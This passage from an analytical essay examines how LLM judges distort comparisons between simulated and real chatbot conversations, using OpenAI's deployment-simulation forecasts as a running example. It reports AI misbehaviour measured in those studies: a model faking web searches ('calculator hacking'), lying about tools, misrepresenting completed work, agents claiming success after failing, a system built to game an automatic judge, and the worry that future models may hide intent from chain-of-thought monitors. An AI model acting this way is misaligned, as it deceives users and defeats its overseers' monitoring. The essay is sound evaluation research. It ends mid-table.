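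*BIASSCOPE* (Lai, Ou and colleagues, 2026) searched for biases automatically. A large model rewrote wrong answers to trigger a suspected bias, for example by making them sound novel, and a smaller judge then chose between the rewritten answer and a correct one. Across seven small open models, the average error rate rose from 42.5% to 49.4%, where guessing would give 50%. This increase overstates the effect of a typical stylistic change, because the researchers kept only the biases that had raised the error rate.

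Both projects show that style can change a judge's verdict, but neither compares real with simulated conversations. A judge's preference for long answers doesn't distort that comparison if the real and simulated answers are equally long. A developer can fairly easily check whether the two sets match in length, formatting and tone.

However, adjusting for one feature at a time may not be enough. Ballı (2026), in *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, asked three judges which of two answers was more faithful to a source, when the answers were identical except for a bullet point in front of one. For answers of one or two words, DeepSeek's model chose the bulleted version 24% of the time in English and 43% in Turkish, but for Turkish answers of 16 words or more, it did so 81% of the time. GLM had a weaker preference for bullets when answers were long, and Gemini almost never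 chose them. If simulated answers are longer than real ones, a judge's formatting bias could therefore point in opposite directions on real and simulated data.

### Missing context

The judge may also have less information on one side. Suppose the furniture shop's order system sometimes fails to log an address change, while the simulator always keeps a complete record. A real bot that truthfully reports an unlogged change will appear to have made it up. If this happens in one of every 2,000 real conversations, the judge will raise 50 false alarms per 100,000 conversations on the real side and none on the simulated side.

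Williams and colleagues offer some evidence on missing context. For several kinds of deception, OpenAI's judge normally reads the model's chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer, which outsiders can't see. The researchers predicted failure rates in actual use from a public collection of older chats, with and without the chain of thought. The predictions were off by an average factor of 2.5 with it and 3.1 without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and both figures also include error from the mismatch between old public chats and current use. The effect of leaving out the chain of thought probably varies by type of failure, because a judge can often spot a rude reply from the reply alone but may need the chain of thought to tell whether a false statement was a lie or a mistake.

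### Varying the data and the judge separately

When judged rates differ between real and simulated data, the difference may come from the data, the judge, or both. One way to find out how much each contributes is to have people and the LLM judge label both kinds of data.

*Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (Rahmani, Ramineni et al., 2025) did this for search engines. Researchers usually test a search engine on a set of queries, with labels for how relevant each passage is to each query. The study used 82 queries from a 2023 competition. People wrote 51 of them, GPT-4 wrote 18, and T5, an older Google model, wrote 13. Human assessors and GPT-4 both graded the passages from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

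| Who wrote the query | Human labels | GPT-4 labels |
|---|---|---|
| People | Fully human test | Like the real side of a same-judge comparison |
| GPT-4 or T5 | Model-written queries, human labels | Like the simulated side of a same-judge comparison |

The column of human labels shows the effect of changing the queries, and each row shows the effect of changing the labeller. If GPT-4 is equally lenient on real and synthetic queries, its leniency cancels in a comparison of the two, but if the labeller's effect differs between them, the comparison is distorted. A same-judge comparison has only the right-hand column, so it can't separate the effect of the queries from the effect of the labeller.

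GPT-4 was more lenient than the human assessors, by 0.28 grades on average. To see whether its leniency depended on the queries, the researchers fitted a regression to 5,740 scores, using two standard measures of search quality, NDCG and MAP. Both run from 0 to 1 and are higher when a system ranks relevant passages near the top.

With human labels, search systems scored 0.059 higher in NDCG on GPT-4's queries than on the other queries, other things being equal. With GPT-4's labels, the advantage was only 0.019, so GPT-4's labels understated it by about two thirds. In MAP, the advantage was 0.030 with human labels and 0.056 with GPT-4's, which nearly doubled it. A researcher who had only GPT-4's labels would have been misled on both measures, in opposite directions.

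These estimates are shaky. Both effects only just reached statistical significance, in a regression with many other terms. GPT-4 wrote only 18 of the queries, and the regression ignored the correlation between scores on the same query, so the true uncertainty is larger than reported. The "other" queries included T5's as well as people's, so the regression didn't compare GPT-4's queries with human ones alone. In a cruder check of how often each labeller used each grade, GPT-4 was about as far from the human assessors on its own queries as on human ones, and somewhat further on T5's.

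The regression and the grade counts cover every combination of query writer and labeller, but the study's plots of system rankings leave out synthetic queries labelled by GPT-4. The plots compare the fully human test only with synthetic queries labelled by humans and with human queries labelled by GPT-4. The conclusion that synthetic tests rank systems reasonably well therefore lacks direct support for the missing combination, which is the one a same-judge comparison would use.

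GPT-4 dates from 2023 and T5 from 2019, so we can infer little about current judges from the figures. The design is still useful, and a developer could copy it with a few hundred conversations if the failure is common enough to appear among them.

### The dispute over circular judging

Search researchers have a longer-running argument about whether LLMs should label relevance at all. A search engine and a relevance judge do nearly the same job, since both estimate whether a passage answers a query. If the same model does both, it will tend to label the passages it chose as relevant, which researchers call circularity.

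Balog and colleagues describe positions that range from rejecting LLM labels completely to replacing human assessors completely. Ian Soboroff rejects LLM labels, while Upadhyay and colleagues defend automatic labelling. In a 2024 competition, system rankings based on LLM labels were similar to those based on human labels, and having people edit the LLM's labels brought no obvious benefit.

Clarke and Dietz replied that a good overall correlation can hide problems among the best systems, which researchers most need to tell apart. They also pointed to an entry that was designed to exploit the automatic judge and came fifth under automatic labels but 28th under human ones. In later experiments, Balog and colleagues found that LLM judges significantly favoured search systems that use LLMs and had trouble detecting small but real differences between systems.

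The two camps' findings are compatible. Leniency toward every system doesn't change the ranking, and a competition with many good and bad systems will produce a high correlation even if the judge misorders a few at the top. But the critics' argument is stronger when someone has built or tuned a system with the judge in mind.

A developer can do this to a simulation without meaning to. Suppose the furniture shop adjusts its simulated customers until the judged failure rate matches last month's real rate. The match then shows only that the adjustment worked. The same is true if the shop uses the judge to discard simulated conversations that look unrealistic, and this tends to remove conversations with failures more often than others.

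### A data fault that looked like judge bias

A mistake in producing the simulated data can also cause differences between judged results. In one case from his own research, Ballı asked judges to choose between a correct answer about a text and a deliberately wrong one that a language model had written.

GLM chose correctly 96% of the time in English but only 64% of the time in Turkish. The result held when the sample grew from 50 items to 500. GLM seemed to have been trained on little Turkish, which Ballı considered a plausible explanation. When he then had Gemini rather than DeepSeek write the wrong answers, GLM's accuracy rose from 61% to 100%. This looked like a genuine interaction between the judge and the model that wrote the text.

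Ballı then read some of the answers and found that a single setting had limited both the judges' verdicts and DeepSeek's answers to five tokens (words or pieces of words). That was enough for a verdict of "A" or "B", but it cut off the answers after about two words. Of DeepSeek's wrong answers, 81% began with a cut-off pleasantry such as "of course", and 12% repeated the correct answer, so the judge had two matching answers to choose between. The rest were other fragments. Gemini's answers had gone through different code without the limit. Once Ballı fixed the setting, GLM scored 100% on DeepSeek's answers too.

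Varying the writer separately from the judge had correctly shown that the problem came from DeepSeek's answers, but it could not show why. Ballı assumed that the answers were what he had asked for, so he drew the wrong conclusion, and more data only made him more confident in it.

He now recommends reading 15 to 20 generated items from each condition before computing anything. If 30% of the items are faulty, reading 13 gives a 99% chance of seeing at least one. This works for common faults like his, but if only one item in 1,000 is faulty, you would have to read about 4,600 for the same chance. In the first example, just 15 extra false alarms per 100,000 simulated conversations are enough to hide the gap.

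### OpenAI's realism checks

OpenAI has tested how closely its simulated conversations resemble real ones. It designed these tests for other purposes, but they are relevant because the judge's error rates on real and simulated conversations would be equal if the two were alike in every way that affects its scores.

In the first test, Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether conversations containing its own responses came from ordinary use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones as evaluations, compared with at least 98.9% for every kind of traditional test. This result is reassuring about the main worry, which was that a model might behave differently if it could tell it was being tested.

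The similarity between the real and simulated conversations is weaker evidence that the judge errs equally on both. Much of it exists because real users wrote the messages in both sets. The detector's false alarms on real traffic often involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and such users also appear in the simulated conversations. The two rates also differ by 260 per 100,000 conversations, far more than the 15 per 100,000 that produced the hidden gap.

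In the same experiment, the real and simulated rates were less alike for a rarer label. Another GPT-5.2 monitor flagged chains of thought in which the model explicitly reasoned that it was being evaluated. It flagged 18 per 100,000 real conversations and 7 per 100,000 simulated ones, a ratio of 2.6. Either the model reasoned this way less often in the simulation or the monitor erred differently on real and simulated conversations, and the rates alone don't show which.

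The second test used a discriminator, a model that tries to tell real from simulated data, on coding work by OpenAI employees. In this setting, the simulation has to invent the results of commands and other tool calls. The discriminator, based on GPT-5.4, saw the start of a session and two endings, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. When the simulator had its full set of aids, such as a copy of the code as it stood at the time, the discriminator picked the simulated ending 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator had no aids, the discriminator picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time.

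This is a demanding test, and the improvement is impressive. However, GPT-5.4 served as both the tool simulator and the discriminator. If it is wrong about what a tool's output looks like, it may produce the wrong output as simulator and accept it as discriminator. The researchers also refined the prompts for both roles over eight rounds, so the simulator became good at fooling this particular discriminator. A different model, or an engineer who knows the tools, might be better at spotting simulated output. The test also covered only internal coding sessions, so it provides no evidence about the ChatGPT conversations behind most of OpenAI's forecasts of failure rates.

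Even a perfect discriminator would reveal little about rare differences. Suppose 15 in 100,000 simulated endings contained an obvious flaw that made the judge raise a false alarm. A discriminator that spotted every flaw and guessed otherwise would mistake the simulated ending for the real one in 49.99% of cases. That is almost exactly the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable, yet the false alarms could hide a fourfold error.

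The test gives even less information about recall, which depends only on conversations that contain a failure. When failures are rare, almost every pair the discriminator is given contains none, so its score would barely change if simulated failures looked nothing like real ones. To compare recall directly, a developer needs confirmed failures from both real and simulated conversations. If the true failure rates were 40 and 10 per 100,000, someone who read 100,000 conversations of each kind would find about 50 failures in total.

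## Failures the judge misses on both sides

Developers usually look for confirmed failures among the conversations the judge has flagged, because reading the rest takes too long. If the judge never flags a kind of failure, they won't find it there. A blind spot is a kind of failure for which the judge's recall is zero or close to it. When one judge labels both real and simulated data, it can easily have the same blind spot on both.

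### Why a total blind spot leaves no trace

Suppose the furniture shop's judge catches every false claim about an order but no false claim about a warranty. In 100,000 real conversations, the bot falsely says 100 times that it has changed an order and 400 times that it has registered a warranty. The simulated conversations also contain 100 false order claims but no false warranty claims, because the simulated customers never ask about warranties. If the judge raises no false alarms, it reports 100 failures on each side, although the true totals are 500 in the real conversations and 100 in the simulated ones.

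The judged rates would match just as well if the simulation contained 400 false warranty claims, or 4,000. As the 40-versus-10 example showed, when a judge has zero recall for a failure, every case it flags is a false alarm, so a larger sample wouldn't reveal the difference.

A judge can also flag many failures without being able to tell them from correct runs. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, built an artificial customer-support desk and used a program to insert faults into correct runs, so that each faulty run had a clean twin to compare with. Four of the six kinds of fault left the bot's reply unchanged, as when the bot refunded the right amount but skipped the eligibility check. A judge that read only the customer's request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these runs, depending on the kind of fault, but it flagged their clean twins just as often.

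This judge's *r* − *f* is zero for those faults, so its judged rate would not change with how common they were. A developer who tested the judge only on known failures might be satisfied with its recall of 76%.

### Four ways to miss a failure

Sometimes the judge has all the evidence and still misses the failure. Mohammadi gave the same model, a small one from 2024, the full record of the bot's actions and told it to check each step. It then flagged every fault that had left the reply unchanged and none of 100 clean runs. But it usually missed invented promises that the program added to otherwise correct replies. One such reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although nothing in the record mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found the procedure correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. Of the four invented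 sentences the program used, the judge caught one, an apology offering a voucher, all eight times, and the other three only once in 42 runs.

A judge may also miss a failure because it can't see the information needed to detect it, however much it knows about the subject. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) describes a user who asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that it could not determine the cost from them. A judge that saw only this reply found nothing wrong in three runs. When it also saw the passages, it flagged the reply, because one passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

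A stronger judge is therefore a poor substitute for the missing material. Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, the most expensive of which cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest. On one benchmark they measured balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity, which is 0.5 for random guessing. All three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source text, and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. The choice of judge made almost no difference, while adding the source text raised *r* − *f* from at most 0.17 to at least 0.55.

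In other cases, the rubric has no category for the failure. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) inserted single errors into AI-written answers to medical questions, then scored the original and altered answers with the same rubric and judge. In one example, the altered answer recommended a hundred times the safe dose, but its score was indistinguishable from the original's. Twelve clinical reviewers checked a sample of the errors and concluded in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or the patient's care.

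A separate experiment with existing pairs of correct and wrong medical answers shows that the rubric matters. When Farrow and colleagues removed only the criteria that checked specific facts, the share of the hardest pairs with tied scores rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known kinds of error improved detection, but someone has to think of the error first, and the new criteria also flagged some of the original answers.

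Finally, the judge may record a failure in a field that doesn't affect the final verdict. In 220 conversations with the ordering bot that Zhang and colleagues studied, 105 of the judge's notes about suspected bugs described problems with the order confirmation step or a similar safeguard, yet all of those conversations passed.

A stronger model mainly helps with failures of recognition. In the other cases, the developer has to give the judge more information, extend the rubric or change the code that turns the judge's output into a verdict.

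### The ordering bot

The bot takes orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. It adds items to a cart and should place the order only after the customer confirms it. Zhang and colleagues had an analyst read whole transcripts, including the tool calls, to find out what the automated check missed. The analyst recorded a problem only if it appeared in several conversations, so the findings leave out one-off mistakes.

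In one batch, the analyst found nine patterns, and the automated check had caught two of them (22%). With so few patterns, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 6% to 55%. In a second batch of 100 conversations, human review confirmed 23 defects and the check had caught none, so the upper end of the 95% interval is 14%. In a third batch, reviewers suspected 147 problems, and a second reviewer tried to refute each one. This left 85 confirmed problems, many of them serious.

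These recall figures describe what the paper calls the operational gate, the part of the software that issues the final pass or fail. The gate fails a conversation only if the bot crashes, gives no response or breaks a hard-coded rule. It does not use the judge's quality scores. In an earlier set of 381 conversations, the gate failed 121, all because the bot had not responded. If the company had compared gate failures in real and simulated conversations, it would mostly have learned how often the bot failed to respond in each.

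The judge wrote suspected-bug notes on 125 of the 220 conversations, and 114 of these notes described a problem with confirmation or the cart. It filed 113 of those 114 under brand voice, one of the rubric's three categories. In one scenario, the customer mentions a dairy allergy partway through and then asks the bot to confirm the order anyway. Whether the bot acts safely depends on what is in the cart, but the judge filed this under brand voice too. The rubric had no category for tracking the order, safeguards, recovery from misunderstandings or safety, which together accounted for half of the 30 patterns that people found across the batches.

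Zhang and colleagues conclude that the problem is mostly routing rather than perception. The judge often detected the defect, but the rubric had no suitable category for it, and the gate would have ignored it anyway. This is encouraging because adding a category or connecting two pieces of software is much easier than making a model better at detecting defects.

However, many of the notes may have been wrong. As a check on the human labels, two annotators independently read 80 conversations without seeing the judge's output. One found defects in 15 and the other in 9, and together they found 16 defective conversations, or 20%. The judge wrote notes on 57% of the conversations in its set. If the two sets are comparable, about two thirds of the notes were false alarms, even if the judge caught every defect the annotators found. A gate that used the notes might then fail nearly half of the sound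 conversations. The annotators missed some defects, so the true figures may be lower, but the study does not measure the notes' false-positive rate.

The judge also has trouble detecting some defects. It did better when a single reply contained the evidence, such as an invented statistic or an answer in the wrong language, than when the evidence was spread over several turns, for example when the cart contained an item the customer had never ordered. Zhang and colleagues predict that new rubric categories would correct the labels but recover few of these failures unless the judge also sees how the cart and the open order change during the conversation.

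All the results come from one bot, one brand and one judge. The simulated conversations deliberately include many complicated orders, which the gate handles worst. The batches are small, and a single analyst identified the 23 defects. The paper therefore claims only that the general pattern, not the percentages, will carry over to other systems. The result of zero flags is a particular problem for developers because the usual statistical correction for an imperfect test requires some flags.

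### How many errors other judges catch

Earlier studies found low recall even without a separate gate between the judge and the verdict. In *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024) had experts label 900 responses by GPT-4 and Llama 2, an open model from Meta, and then asked 12 models whether each response contained an error. The table shows recall on GPT-4's errors in three tasks.

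| Judge | Writing maths problems | Checking claims against evidence | Answering questions that may rest on false facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (January 2024 version) | 60% | 12% | 13% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 36% | 39% | 26% |
| Human experts | 82% | 96% | 86% |

GPT-4 was usually right when it reported an error, but it reported few. The stronger of the 12 models tended to have fewer false alarms and lower recall. Asking a model five times and combining the answers did not help, and neither did a majority vote of several models. These models are now very old, and the tasks were chosen to be difficult, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest.

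GPT-4 was much better at finding Llama 2's errors than its own, with a recall of 55% on checking claims and 62% on the questions. Llama 2's errors were probably not easier to spot, since Claude 3 Opus found fewer of them than of GPT-4's on both tasks. GPT-4 may have had particular trouble with the mistakes it tended to make itself. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns of this risk when one GPT model judges another's clinical text.

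More recent evidence for such shared ignorance is weak. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) tested judges on AI agents that operate phone apps. With a simple judging method, GPT-5-mini accepted 37.5% of failed runs by agents from its own family and 10.7% of those by other agents. Other judges were also more lenient on the runs from GPT-5-mini's family. After allowing for this, GPT-5-mini's excess leniency was 11 percentage points, which was barely significant. The excess averaged 2 points across six judging methods, a difference that could easily be chance. Qwen2.5-VL-72B was stricter with its own family.

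*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) studied a more practical task. Fourteen models wrote feedback on 366 faulty programs by school pupils, and then all 14 judged the feedback. Experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, so a judge with rates of exactly 96% and 25% would agree with the experts 91% of the time. Its *r* − *f* would be only 0.21, so under equal error a same-judge comparison would show about a fifth of any true difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the most invalid feedback, 53.5%, but it also rejected 16% of the valid feedback.

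Newer studies still find large gaps. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies almost exactly the problem that worries the furniture shop, agents that report success when the record shows failure. It tested five judges and five prompts on τ²-bench, the successor to the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, and also gave a judge the full task specification. No configuration scored above 0.65 on AUROC, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. The judges seemed to rely on how confident the agent's closing message sounded instead of checking whether anything had changed.

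*Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026) used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, to judge 30 failed runs and 10 successful ones. It flagged none of the successful runs but answered "no mistake" for more than a third of the failed ones. A software engineer who read the same pages gave that answer for 7 of the 30 failed runs and flagged one successful run. Some of the failures may be hard to see in a transcript, which would account for some of the judge's misses. Judges based on GPT-6 showed the opposite tendency, so not all recent models tend to pass failed runs.

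A judge can achieve high recall when it is told what to look for. In *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026), a study of AI agents with long-term memory, the judge caught 61 of 62 confidentiality violations and 55 of 64 authorization violations. It also falsely flagged 95 of the 793 cases without a confidentiality violation, a false-positive rate of 12%. At that rate, false alarms would far outnumber correct detections for any failure as rare as those in OpenAI's forecasts.

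OpenAI reports that AI judges reviewing its conversations found some problems that users seemed unable to notice. This is good evidence that user complaints alone are not a sufficient measure of failures, but we can't tell from it how many problems both the users and the judges missed.

### When an audit finds nothing new

A developer may try to cover the gaps in a rubric with an open-ended audit, in which a model looks for kinds of failure that nobody has listed yet. Unlisted failures may still be common even if the audit finds nothing new. OpenAI's deployment simulation includes such an audit, and the researchers explain the reasoning for treating an empty result as evidence against common unlisted failures precisely enough to test it.

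Their third preregistered hypothesis was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in ChatGPT traffic at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 or more. An audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 found no new kind, which is consistent with the hypothesis. Williams and colleagues derive the threshold from the following premises:

- The sample contains about 700,000 conversations.
- The audit has perfect recall for any new kind of failure that appears at least 10 times in the sample.
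- There are at most 10 new kinds.
- The chance that any sufficiently common kind appears fewer than 10 times should be at most 5%, which allows 0.5% for each of the 10 kinds.

The threshold is 2.86 per 100,000, the rate at which a failure would appear 20 times on average in a sample of 700,000. The chance that a failure this common appears fewer than 10 times in such a sample is about 0.5%.

The seemingly arbitrary limit of 10 new kinds has little effect on the threshold. Allowing 100 kinds would raise it only to about 3.4 per 100,000. The assumption of perfect recall matters far more. If the audit recognises only one in five occurrences of a failure and still needs to recognise 10 before it reports a new kind, the sample must contain 100 occurrences for the audit to recognise 20 on average. The threshold then rises to about 14 per 100,000.

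| Share of occurrences the audit recognises | Highest rate that could plausibly escape it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| 100% | 2.86 |
| 50% | 5.7 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 5% | 57 |
| 0 | no limit |

At zero recall there is no bound, because the audit would find nothing however common the failure was. The figure of 14 depends on the audit recognising a fifth of the occurrences of every kind of failure. If it recognised one kind perfectly and missed four others entirely, its average recall across the five would also be 20%, but finding no failures would put no bound on how common those four were. The results for the ordering bot suggest that blind spots tend to be uneven in this way.

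Williams and colleagues state that they assume perfect recall, and they have some evidence that their audit is sensitive. GPT-5.1 introduced a behaviour they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It is the only significant new misalignment that they know of in ChatGPT traffic during the releases they studied. The audit detected the behaviour when they later ran it on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1, so running it before release would have revealed the problem. Calculator hacking is a fairly subtle failure, and the audit found it even though it had no category for it.

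The researchers call this encouraging but limited evidence, because it comes from a single, relatively common behaviour. OpenAI's judge flagged calculator hacking in 11 of every 100,000 replies by the next model, GPT-5.2, about four times the threshold, so a rarer failure would be a harder test. OpenAI also knew about the behaviour when it ran this retrospective test, and it could not have run one on a failure that every detection method had missed.

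Repeating the audit after release doesn't remove the problem. The researchers check real conversations for important kinds of failure that their list had missed, but if the audit can't detect a failure in simulated conversations, it probably can't detect it in real ones. OpenAI validated its judges on the failures it already tracks. This helps estimate how often those failures occur, but it doesn't show what share of unknown kinds of failure the audit would find.

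New blind spots could also develop. Williams and colleagues note that detecting deception often depends on the model revealing its intent in its chain of thought. They think this generally works today, but future models might reason less legibly, leave out important steps or learn to hide their intentions. The judge would then miss more failures in both simulated and real conversations. Both judged failure rates would fall, so the new model would seem safer and the prediction would seem accurate.

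## What close agreement between judged rates shows

OpenAI has published forecasts from its deployment simulation and the rates it later measured, and the same judge labelled the data behind both. For each result, we can therefore ask how much of the agreement the judge alone could have produced.

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, each time by replaying conversations with the previous model. GPT-5 Thinking checked the simulated replies, and later the real ones, for 20 kinds of failure. Eleven are disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as inventing a search result.

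The researchers made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively, when those models were already in use. They fixed the forecasts for GPT-5.4 before looking at the outcomes.

### Forecasts and outcomes

There are 60 pairs of forecast and measured rates, one for each combination of failure and release. The two sets of rates have a correlation of 0.91 on a log scale, where a rise from 1 to 10 counts as much as a rise from 10 to 100. OpenAI gives the median error as a factor of 1.5, so if a failure occurs in 10 per 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. The worst errors were roughly ten times larger.

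The table shows six of the 20 failures for GPT-5.4. All figures are judged rates per 100,000 replies.

| Failure | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
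| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The most impressive forecast was for lying about tools. The judged rate more than tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and the simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. The worst forecast, for calculator hacking, was too low by a factor of 21. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

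### How one judge can produce a high correlation

When two measurements use the same method, they may agree partly because of the method. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske made this point in 1959 in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. If people rate themselves on two unrelated traits in one questionnaire, the scores may correlate only because some people choose high numbers whatever the question. Psychologists now call this shared method variance. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and required agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity.

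When the same judge scores both real and simulated data, it may be too quick to flag some kinds of failure but not others. Those failures will then have high judged rates in both sets of data, and the rates will correlate even if the simulation is bad.

Suppose the furniture shop tracks three types of failure, and the judge catches every case of each but also raises false alarms. The rates below are per 100,000 conversations.

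| Failure | True rate, simulated | True rate, real | False alarms on each side | Judged rate, simulated | Judged rate, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude reply | 2 | 8 | 3 | 5 | 11 |
| False claim about an order | 8 | 2 | 30 | 38 | 32 |
| Overconfident product advice | 5 | 5 | 300 | 305 | 305 |

The simulation is misleading here. It makes the rarer of the first two failures look four times as common as the other, and the true rates in the real and simulated data have a correlation of −0.93 on a log scale. Yet the judged rates have a correlation of 0.98, almost entirely because the judge's false alarm rates differ a hundredfold between the failures but are the same for both datasets.

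The median error is misleading too. The true rates are off by factors of 4, 4 and 1, with a median of 4. The judged rates are off by factors of 2.2, 1.2 and 1, with a median of 1.2, which is lower than OpenAI's 1.5.

Missed failures can also raise the correlation. If the judge raised no false alarms but had a recall of 100%, 10% and 1% on the three failures, the judged rates would have a correlation of 0.86. But each forecast would still be off by the same factor as before, so a developer who checked each failure separately would notice the problem.

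OpenAI's published rates limit how many of the judge's flags could be false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags a constant share of replies for some failure, then apart from sampling noise, that share can't exceed the lowest rate it reports for the failure. For calculator hacking, the lowest rate in the first table is 1.7 per 100,000 replies, so constant false alarms could account for at most 1.7 of GPT-5.4's 35.2 flags per 100,000. For lying about tools, they could account for at most 65 of 206.8. But for misrepresenting work completion the limit is 256, so nearly all the flags could be false alarms, and a forecast within 9% of the measured rate is weak evidence that the simulation is accurate.

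The correlation of 0.91 is also weak evidence because some failures are much more common than others, and this pattern changes little from one model to the next. For the 20 failures in GPT-5.4, the published forecasts correlate with GPT-5.4's measured rates at 0.88, and GPT-5.2's measured rates correlate with them at 0.87. Predicting that the rates would stay the same, without running any simulation, would have given almost as high a correlation.

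### Predicting the direction of change

A more demanding test is whether the simulation predicts which failures will become more common and which less. Comparing the old and new models' simulated rates gives the predicted direction of each change, and comparing their real rates gives the actual direction. If the false alarms are constant, they cancel out in both comparisons.

Suppose that the old version of the furniture shop's bot committed each of the three failures 5 times per 100,000 conversations, in both the simulated and the real data. Its judged rates would be 8, 35 and 305. The simulation predicts that with the new version, the judged rate of rude replies will fall from 8 to 5 and that of false order claims will rise from 35 to 38. In the real data, the rate of rude replies rises to 11 and that of false order claims falls to 32. With enough conversations, the developer would see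 that the simulation got both directions wrong, despite the correlation of 0.98.

For disallowed content, OpenAI's simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of the 13 cases where the measured rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between one model and the next. OpenAI's standard test, which uses real prompts that caused earlier models to fail, was right in 7 of the 13. Three of its six misses concerned extremism, where it found no failures in any of the models and therefore predicted no change. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the standard test in 7, a much smaller advantage. Still, a constant rate of false alarms can't explain why the simulation was right so often.

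Because the cutoff of 1.5 applies to changes in judged rates, it tends to exclude failures that the judge detects poorly. In the furniture shop, the true rate of rude replies rose by a factor of 1.6 and the true rate of false order claims fell by a factor of 2.5, but the judged rates changed by factors of only 1.4 and 1.1. Both failures would therefore fall below the cutoff, and the simulation's two wrong predictions would not count against it.

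Below the cutoff, OpenAI's simulation predicted the direction correctly in 8 of 14 cases, and the challenging prompts did so in 9. Many of these changes were probably too small for anyone to predict. The rate for self-harm, for example, fell from 5.6 to 5.5 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. But some may have been larger changes that false alarms concealed.

A judge's errors can also change when the model does, and then they no longer cancel. On the challenging prompts for hate, the share of replies that passed fell from 94% for GPT-5.4 to 87% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI traced the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content, and its policies allow such translations. If GPT-5.5 was more willing to translate such text, the judged rate of hate would rise both in a simulation and in actual use. The forecast would count as correct because the simulation had predicted a change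 in the model's behaviour, even though that change had nothing to do with hate.

Changes in style could have a similar effect. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) reports that on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, GPT-5.4's replies averaged 3,311 characters and GPT-5.2's averaged 2,676. If longer replies make a judge more or less likely to flag a failure, the judged rate will move in the same direction in the simulation and in actual use.

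The same caution applies to comparisons between two models within a simulation, which OpenAI still makes. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, Futurum Group's analysis of that model's release, reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for severe misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol. This means half as many failures only if the judge's errors were similar for both models.

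### Competing with the previous model's rates

Williams and colleagues also compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, that each failure would be exactly as common as in the previous model. The same judge measured the previous model's rates, so its constant errors help the simple forecast as much as they help the simulation. To beat the simple forecast, the simulation therefore has to predict something beyond those errors.

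The preregistered test used a score called the binomial negative log-likelihood, which measures how surprising the outcome would be if the forecast were right. If *q* is the forecast and the judge flags *K* of *N* replies, then

score = −[*K*·ln *q* + (*N* − *K*)·ln(1 − *q*)] / *N*,

and lower is better. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the better score for 11 of the 20 failures, but its average score was slightly worse than that of the simple forecast. The test gave *p* = 0.66, so it provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall.

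Common failures affect this average most. The forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5 for fabricated facts and 21 for calculator hacking, but the error on fabricated facts worsened the simulation's average more. The excellent forecast for lying about tools offset nearly all of that effect. Because the result depends so heavily on three failures, the test is also weak evidence that the simulation adds nothing.

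The researchers point out that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which favours the simple forecast. The simulation had the lower error (measured as a factor) for 8 of the 11 failures whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for 3 of the other 9.

This pattern is partly arithmetic. The error of the simple forecast is, by definition, the factor by which the rate changed, so choosing the failures that changed most means choosing those on which the simple forecast did worst. Almost any other forecast would look better on them. There is a practical reason for the choice, since developers most need a warning about large changes. But before release they don't know which rates will change, so they can't decide to trust the simulation only for those.

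OpenAI registered its first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026. It revised them on April 20, after the model's release, because it had made the simulation more realistic. The researchers first looked at the outcomes the next day, and then found two mistakes in their analysis. A programming error had made the forecasts from challenging prompts look worse than they were. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which weakened the simple forecast.

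The table shows for how many failures the simulation had the better score at each stage, and the *p*-value for the average.

| Stage | Against the previous model's rates | Against challenging prompts |
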